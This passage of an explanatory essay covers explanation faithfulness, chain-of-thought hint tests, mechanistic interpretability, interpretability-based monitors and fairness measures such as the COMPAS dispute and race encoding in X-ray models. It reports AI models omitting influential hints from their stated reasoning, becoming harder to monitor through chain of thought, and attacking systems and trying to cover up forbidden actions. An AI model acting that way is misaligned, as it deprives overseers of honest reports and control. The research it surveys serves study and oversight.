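Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. One common measure, comprehensiveness, is how far the output falls after removing the features that an explanation lists as important, and a larger fall is better. Another, sufficiency, is how far it falls after removing everything else, and a smaller fall is better. For example, a risk score might give 50 points to patients with a fever, a high white-cell count or both, and 10 points to patients over 65. An elderly patient with both symptoms scores 60. Removing the fever changes nothing, because the white-cell count still earns the 50 points, but removing her age lowers the score by 10. An explanation that names only her age therefore does better on comprehensiveness than one that names only the fever. The fever explanation does better on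 sufficiency, because the fever alone gives her 50 points and her age alone gives 10. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines reversals of this kind, in which two accepted measures rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders.

Removing features can also produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data, such as a sentence with many words missing, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict how altering the input changes the output, and only if the model was trained on such altered inputs.

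The newest measurements suggest that attributions contain some information about what a network computed, but not much. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP were better than random choice at finding the words that mattered in 100 examples from one small model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the measured effects of changing those features. The scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with their direction, which is what an applicant most needs to know when deciding whether to raise or lower something.

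### Would a perfect explanation be the model itself?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a post hoc explanation of a black box is wrong for some inputs unless it matches the model perfectly, in which case it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. This is part of her case for using simpler models when the stakes are high.

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard accepts that there is a trade-off but compares it to the one in writing a summary. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out most of the book, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Shorter summaries are easier to take in, but they tend to contain more sentences that the original doesn't support. An explanation of a network likewise has to balance brevity against faithfulness, and how much detail is worth keeping depends on the reader.

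The comparison shows that an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. "One more unit of income would raise your limit by 1" is short and exactly true of the credit network for this applicant, though it isn't a copy of the model. Rudin's dilemma applies to an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, such as a decision tree trained to imitate a network. It is a weaker objection to a single statement that someone can check by running the network. But an applicant usually has only the explanation, and can't check it against the network the way a reader can check a summary against the book.

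### When a model states its own reasoning

Language models can produce explanations of their own answers without a separate explanation method. Many write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text is itself an output of the network and may leave out something the network used, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

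The usual test adds a hint to a question. Suppose a model correctly answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when researchers ask again and add that a professor thinks the answer is C. The hint probably changed the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *CRoS* (2026) gives the rate as the share of chains of thought that acknowledge the hint's influence, counting only questions on which a wrong hint turned a right answer into the hinted one. If hints change 80 answers and 20 of those chains of thought acknowledge the influence, the rate is 25%.

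In 2025 Anthropic tested whether two models trained to reason at length would mention the hints they had used to answer questions. According to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%). A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will often miss them.

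These rates depend heavily on the judging method. Young reports that different ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases changed the overall rate by 12.9 percentage points. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), only 36% of the hint mentions that the automated judge flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones.

In the same paper, Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short text has to omit most of what a network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Their argument is similar to Søgaard's point about summaries, and it is fair for minor influences. It is less persuasive when the hint reversed the answer, because a summary that omits the deciding factor is misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

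Other tests change the chain of thought itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes how researchers cut the reasoning short, remove steps or insert errors, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need that part of the text. Some failures are visible without such edits. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites models that answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasons each time.

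According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's stated reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model can't solve the problem without it. Anthropic's questions didn't require written reasoning, so its low rates may not carry over to harder tasks. But newer models need the text less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, and that the model can do many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind also says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that its chain of thought is still legible and informative. Neither statement gives a rate that can be compared with Young's. When a model solves a problem without writing anything down, there is no stated reasoning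 to test, and its steps exist only in the activity of its hidden units.

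## Can researchers read a network's internal workings?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's hidden units compute, in enough detail to explain the steps from input to output. An attribution only scores the inputs. On O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic compares the work to studying a mouse. Researchers look for parts that become active in certain situations, guess what a part does, then turn it off and check whether the behaviour stops.

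### Features, directions and circuits

A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A layer with three units produces three activations, which define a point in three-dimensional space. A layer with a thousand units gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Researchers call such a space the layer's activation space.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes the simplest way to find a concept in a model's activations. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages the activations. If the average is (0.8, 0, 0.35), the line from zero to that point is a candidate direction for "cat". To measure how far another text points the same way, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the average and adds up the results. A text with activations (1, 0,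 0.4) scores 0.8 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.94, and one with (0, 1, 0) scores 0.

A feature is a concept that a network represents in its activations, usually as a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that people can recognise across contexts, and adds that it need not match any human category. A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out a task. In the small credit network, hidden unit B is active exactly when savings exceed income, so "savings exceed income" is a feature with its own unit. B's connections to the inputs and the limit form a very small circuit.

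### Three features in two units

According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks store more features than they have units by giving the features overlapping directions. A network would be much easier to read if each feature had its own unit.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative, and the network must represent three features, law, football and rain. Their directions could be 120 degrees apart, with law at (1, 0), football at (−0.5, 0.87) and rain at (−0.5, −0.87). If a text covers several subjects, the layer's activations are the sum of their directions. A later layer can read each feature by computing the same multiply-and-add score as for "cat" and setting negative results to zero.

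| Subjects in the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Law score | Football score | Rain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Law and football | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly for one subject at a time, but two come out at half strength and three cancel out. It therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Larger layers have more room, because a space with thousands of dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another, and features along such directions barely interfere. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network at Anthropic that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons, so it had to either share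 neurons among features or leave most features out.

Someone studying unit 1 by itself would find that it responds to all three subjects. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. But a polysemantic unit doesn't prove superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If there were only two features, with law at (0.7, 0.7) and football at (0.7, −0.7), both units would respond to both subjects even though each feature could have had its own unit.

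### Separating the features again

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its input is a list of activations $x$ from one layer of the original network. It turns them into a longer list $h$, then uses $h$ to rebuild the input as $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d h + b_d$$

The $W$'s and $b$'s are the autoencoder's own weights and biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training lowers the loss

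$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

The first term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second penalises activity in $h$, so that training favours descriptions with few active entries, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers want $h$ rather than the copy, because each entry of $h$ stands for a candidate feature. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the matching column of $W_d$ as that feature's direction. In the example, an ideal autoencoder would turn the activations (1, 0) into law 1, football 0, rain 0.

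Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can also adjust its strength and see how the model's output changes. When Anthropic boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept bringing up the bridge even when it was irrelevant, according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.

The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn features that the network doesn't have. A text about law and football gives the activations (0.5, 0.87), and describing them as two features of strength 1 gives a penalty of 2$\lambda$. An autoencoder with a fourth entry in $h$ could learn (0.5, 0.87) as a single direction, which reduces the penalty to $\lambda$. If such texts are common, training may produce a "law and football" feature, though the network stores the two subjects separately. The features researchers find therefore depend partly on how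 long they make $h$.

The method disappointed many of its supporters. Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2024 and 2025, strategies that had worked on very simple models were failing on real ones, and different teams were finding different features in the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to unrelated text. For practical jobs such as lie detection, using features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

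### One circuit, from question to intervention

Some circuits have still been informative. Anthropic researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the next line. TIME reports that, at the line break, Claude was already representing words that rhyme with "grab it", and that it then wrote the second line to end in "rabbit".

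In a smaller study published in *Circuits Updates* in November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user meant to use the answer to cause harm, it got only 48.1% right. Guessing would give about 50%, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model had lost track of the right answer or was failing to use it.

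Goel and colleagues considered several explanations, including that the model comes to treat the wrong answer as factually correct when the context is harmful. Their evidence pointed to the attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and a similar list, called a key, at each earlier position. It then multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The higher the total, the more information the head takes from that position.

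The researchers found that a refusal feature in the query combined with harm-detection features in the keys to lower the score of the correct answer. Suppose an attention head normally gives the correct answer a score of 4 and the wrong one a score of 2. Under the usual formula for converting scores into shares, the correct answer gets 88% of the head's attention. If the refusal and harm features together subtract 3 from its score, its share drops to 27%.

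If the refusal feature is responsible, suppressing it should restore the right answers, even with the harmful statement still in place. Goel and colleagues suppressed a single refusal feature and accuracy rose to 93%, so the correct answer was evidently still available inside the model.

The intervention restored about 87% of the lost accuracy, but it concerned a single behaviour, which is a tiny share of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The result also does not explain how the model knew the answers. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as they would a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting.

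### Do single neurons have one meaning?

Researchers built autoencoders because they had given up on interpreting neurons one at a time. In the best-known example of the difficulty, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this example to argue that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small language model Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

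Nick Cammarata started that OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that he and others misread the evidence. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shapes. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

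In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks most apparent mixtures of jobs arise when a neuron takes on related jobs during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

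He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but in the new version 99–100% were. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not the main obstacle to interpreting that network.

In November, Anthropic published a related paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the signal that later layers use. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a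 neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Neurons also seem to be practical units for tracing circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features. They trace circuits directly on neurons, which avoids training a second network that might add features of its own.

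The dispute is partly about what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata says his percentages depend on that definition and on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. *DUNE* (2026) shows neurons in a small Gemma model that are hard to sum up in one description, including one that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. These are only a few examples from a very small model, and Cammarata expects neurons in larger models to be more specialized.

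Counting poles also makes a network look tidier. In the two-unit example above, unit 1 is positive only for law, and unit 2 is positive only for football and negative only for rain. Three of the four poles respond to just one feature each, yet the layer stores three features in two units. A high percentage of single-feature poles therefore doesn't rule out superposition, although a network that packed hundreds of unrelated features into each unit probably wouldn't score 90%.

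The figures of 1.7% and 90% for readable neurons come from different models and standards, so they don't show a jump in the share that is readable, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. For GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a big improvement, but it too reflects a different standard as well as better tools.

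A fairer test is whether a description predicts cases its author hasn't seen, since a clever person can invent a common theme for almost any list. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as rough as "geography" would distinguish passages that activate a Colorado neuron from most of it. Using the descriptions to simulate neurons was harder. When they switched a neuron off and put the simulation in its place, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

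They also set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each run in the layers they studied, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, so zeroing weak activations could disrupt a rare, dangerous behaviour that depended on them and hardly change the loss. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

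### From full understanding to monitoring

Two of the leading teams no longer treat full understanding as their main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The Anthropic team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

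One reason is that a model's mechanisms have proved difficult to explain completely. Lindsey also cites urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

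Researchers have had more success translating internal activity into text. One tool is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Like a gradient explanation, it uses slopes. Researchers measure how small changes in a layer's activity would affect later activity, average the results over many positions in many texts, and get one fixed table that converts the layer's activity into words. If someone asks for the capital of the country where the Rhine reaches the sea, a good readout would show "Netherlands" before the model answers "Amsterdam". Other tools use a separate language model to describe activity in whole sentences.

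Such translations now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Part of the difficulty with the lens is that noisy slopes corrupt the average, so the improved version groups similar activity, largely discards the groups that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious words. A translation can also be fluent but wrong, like any other post hoc explanation. A monitor that misses a dangerous plan does most harm if people have stopped looking for other signs of it.

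Researchers who understand only part of a network's internal workings can still find things that ordinary tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and individual neurons helped show how. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

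### How much of the black box is left?

Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers to call a network a glass box because researchers can see everything inside, though "we just don't know what it means yet" (quoted in Harvard's *'A beautiful puzzle'*). Recent work on neurons explains what many of the visible parts mean, so it is no longer accurate to call the inside of a network unreadable.

Understanding what the parts do together takes much more than knowing what each one means. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and a person who spent one minute on each would need 5,120 hours. Even if only the strongest 8% mattered for each word the model produced, there would still be about 24,000 neurons to examine per word. AI agents can examine them instead, but people then depend on the agents' summaries and have to check those too.

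Combinations of neurons are harder to check than single neurons. Nanda jokes in the Hindustan Times article that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A clear description of each neuron would not reveal the plan. Similarly, the philosopher David Chalmers points out in The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* that finding the concept "war" active in a system doesn't show whether the system believes a war is happening or is trying to start one.

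Horvitz and West warned in June 2026 that understanding is falling behind capability, and the evidence mostly fits their warning. Tools for reading neurons have improved quickly, and Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters. But researchers have traced only a few behaviours from input to output, and newer models do more of their work without writing it down. As testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the leading companies keep their models' designs secret, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to those models.

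Nobody understands how a large network produces most of its outputs, so in that sense it is still a black box. For a chosen output, though, researchers can now often find some of the steps and test them. A lender that uses a large network to set credit limits could look for neurons that respond to an applicant's income, switch them off and see whether her limit changes. This would be better evidence of what the network computed than a SHAP score, but it would not show that the lender had found every way her income affected the result.

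## What does fairness require, and can an opaque model be checked for it?

A lender that never asks about ethnicity can still treat ethnic groups differently, because an applicant's address, income or school may reveal much the same information. Checking for this requires a measurable definition of fairness. Researchers have proposed many, and a model that satisfies one often violates another.

### Measures of fairness

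Suppose a court uses a tool that labels some defendants high risk. Two groups have 1,000 defendants each, and their base rates (the shares who go on to reoffend) are 50% and 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffend, labelled low risk | 200 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled low risk | 300 | 580 |

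*Equal selection rates*, or statistical parity, requires the tool to label the same share of each group high risk. The tool labels 50% of group A and 30% of group B high risk, so it fails this criterion.

*Equal error rates* would require the model to make mistakes equally often in both groups about people who behave alike. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders labelled low risk, is 40% in both groups, but the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, is 40% in group A and 17% in group B.

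*Equal predictive value*, or predictive parity, requires a high-risk label to be right equally often in both groups. The label is right 60% of the time in each, so the tool passes.

All three measures are group averages, so a lender could equalise approval rates by approving members of one group at random. *Individual fairness* instead requires that similar people get similar results. It resembles local robustness, except that the distance between two inputs must measure how similar two people are for the purpose of the decision. Someone has to choose that distance, for example by deciding whether a nurse and a self-employed plumber with the same income are equally good borrowers.

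*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person's result would have been the same if she had belonged to a different group. The small credit network from earlier gives a limit of 5 to a woman with savings of 2 and income of 3. Suppose employers in her field underpay women, and a man with her career would earn 4. His limit would be 6, so the network isn't counterfactually fair, even though sex isn't one of its inputs. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, draw a diagram of such effects for university admissions. In the diagram, race affects the outcome both directly and through choice of department, qualifications, hobbies and address. Some of these routes may be fair and others unfair, and we can't tell which from the data.

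### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among people who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk rating.

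Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica showed that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning here that defendants with the same score had the same chance of reoffending, regardless of race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that ProPublica's figures on error rates and Northpointe's figures on predictive value were both correct.

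COMPAS, which is not a deep network, is opaque because its formula is secret. ProPublica could still count its errors using each defendant's score, race and later criminal record.

### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

Chouldechova's explanation is a piece of arithmetic. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, PPV the predictive value of a high-risk label, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The tool correctly labels a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group high risk. For every correct label there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, and all of these fall on the share $1-p$ who don't reoffend. So

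$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

In the example, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups. At a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.40. At a base rate of 0.3, the first fraction falls to 0.43 and the false positive rate to about 0.17. If the groups have different base rates, a tool with equal predictive values can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates, unless it makes no false positives.

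In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the two groups had had equal predictive values and false negative rates, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

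Closing the gap by raising group B's false positive rate to 40% would mean wrongly labelling 280 people in that group as high-risk instead of 120, and only 39% of the group's high-risk labels would then be correct. If the gap remains, and high-risk defendants get three years in prison while the rest get one, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve about five and a half months longer on average than their counterparts in group B.

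Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar one for probability scores. They start from three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
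- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If reoffenders score $x$ on average and everyone else scores $y$, then

$$px + (1-p)y = p, \quad \text{so} \quad y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x)$$

If $x$ is 0.6 in both groups, $y$ has to be 0.4 in the group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.17 in the group with a base rate of 0.3. The two groups have the same $y$ only when $x$ = 1, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

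The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a deep network, a readable table of points and a human judge. Making the model understandable would therefore not remove the conflict. A better algorithm wouldn't remove it either, because the proof holds even if the true probability for every combination of features is known.

Both results take the recorded outcomes as given. For criminal risk tools, the recorded outcome is usually rearrest. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a tool can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating how much crime that group commits. Neither result determines which fairness measure to give up. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime.

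### Auditing a model from outside

ProPublica's method works on any black box if auditors know each person's group and the true outcome. Often they don't know the outcome, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

Matched applications avoid this problem because they require no outcomes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to labour economists who answered real job advertisements with fictitious applications that differed only in whether the name sounded White or Black, then compared the callbacks. Such audits now have legal uses. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

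Language models are easy to audit this way because they can answer thousands of applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models for racial discrimination, using 24,024 pairs of résumés for each model. It measured the callback rate for White applicants minus the rate for Black applicants. If a model gave different answers to one pair in ten, the margin of error with this many pairs would be about 0.4 percentage points, so even a small gap would show up.

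Audits of language models for demographic bias have so far produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several earlier audits. One, with 750,000 prompts, found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names. Another found that hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended on the wording of the prompt. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports a preregistered test in hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them made about as much difference as the demographic cues.

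A null result is a good reason to distrust a verdict, favourable or not, that relies on one way of asking the question. It doesn't prove that the models are unbiased, since correcting for 36 comparisons makes small effects harder to detect.

A test that changes only the name also misses every other detail that can reveal a person's group. The pain study cites models that made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and résumés that still revealed demographic identity after identifying details were removed. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models can infer an applicant's demographics from a college affiliation and become biased, without any sign of this bias in their written reasoning.

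The main problem opacity adds is that it hides which inputs stand in for a protected trait. An outcome audit can reveal that a model treats two groups differently, but not which inputs are responsible. An auditor can change the college listed on an application and see whether the decision changes, but only after thinking to test colleges. If the model is a short table of points, anyone can see that the college counts and ask whether it should. A neural network may instead combine a hundred details that each look harmless, which also gives an applicant little specific to contest.

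### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99, and with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on datasets they had not trained on.

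Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out how the networks identified patients' race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. No single region of the image was essential, and one ninth of it was usually enough. Networks also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team weren't sure they were looking at an X-ray. The researchers concluded that it might be impossible to make such a network "colorblind" by removing the information about race.

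Later work has found some likely sources of the signal. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite one study that predicted race using only the number of pixels at each brightness, and another that traced much of the ability to predict race to technical settings such as the angle of the X-ray. *RadDiff* (2026) also attributes most of this ability to non-biological factors. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that the signal in heart MRI scans came mainly from outside the heart, from fat under the skin and image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* could not reproduce accurate race prediction from heart ultrasound.

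So the networks may partly be detecting how hospitals take pictures of different patients. That can't fully explain the X-ray results, because Gichoya and colleagues also got good predictions when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

Gichoya and colleagues also showed that a diagnostic network's internal features contain information about race, by training a new final layer to predict race from them. But as with information about hospitals, a network may contain this information without using it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that sorts blue shapes from orange ones using two features. A different weighted sum of the same two features might separate circles from crosses, even though the network doesn't use shape to decide colour.

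The evidence on whether diagnostic networks use race is mixed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of chest X-ray models and found that those whose features revealed more about patients' demographics also had larger differences in error rates between groups. For models detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71 when the groups were racial. This suggests that the models use race, but something else about how they were trained could have affected both their features and their error rates.

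Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested more directly whether disease classifiers use race. They took the internal features of six pretrained models, subtracted whatever a linear formula could predict from a patient's race, and trained new disease classifiers on the rest. Before the subtraction, a simple classifier could tell Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83. Subtracting race lowered the AUC for detecting disease by only 0.0015 on average, while subtracting heart failure lowered it by 0.018. The gaps in AUC between racial groups averaged 0.069, far more than race's small contribution could explain.

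However, a more complex classifier could still recover race after the subtraction, with an AUC of 0.91, so the models may use race in ways this test mostly misses. A model could also give everyone in one group slightly higher scores, which would change that group's error rates but could leave the AUC almost the same.

The patients can also differ. Glocker and colleagues found that differences in error rates between racial groups shrank but did not disappear when they adjusted the test data for factors such as age and how common the disease was. But not every gap is a statistical accident. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a leading model with board-certified radiologists on the same tasks and found consistently larger gaps for the model, which missed disease more often in groups such as Black women.

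### Repairs to the data and the training

Developers who find an unfair difference can change the data, the training or the threshold at which a score leads to action.

The simplest change to the data is to give underrepresented groups more weight. Another option is to remove parts of the input that may carry the unwanted signal. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the area around the lungs. At a hospital the network hadn't trained on, the AUC for predicting race from the network's features fell from 0.623 to 0.593, and the AUC for diagnosis barely changed. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at that hospital but rose slightly at the training hospital, so the benefit was small and uncertain. Blacking out everything except the lungs hid race better but made diagnosis clearly worse at the new hospital.

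Changing how a model is trained can do more. Adversarial training against group information adds a second network that predicts a patient's group from the first network's features, and adjusts the first network to make those predictions fail. Another method focuses training on whichever group has the highest loss. Yang and colleagues found that the false negative rates of their initial models for detecting an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and patients under 40. Both methods could close this gap at the hospital that supplied the training data, with similar AUCs.

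Closing such gaps made other disparities worse. Among the models Yang and colleagues trained to recognise X-rays with no sign of disease, those with the most equal error rates tended to have the most unequal calibration, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Models that were fairer at the original hospital also tended to be less fair elsewhere in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and demographic trait. One model had almost equal false positive rates for men and women at its own hospital. At another hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the model wrongly labelled a larger share of sick women than sick men as healthy.

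On average, the models that stayed fairest at new hospitals were those whose internal features revealed the least about which groups patients belonged to. A hospital with access to a model's features can measure how much they reveal before using the model, even if nobody can explain its diagnoses.

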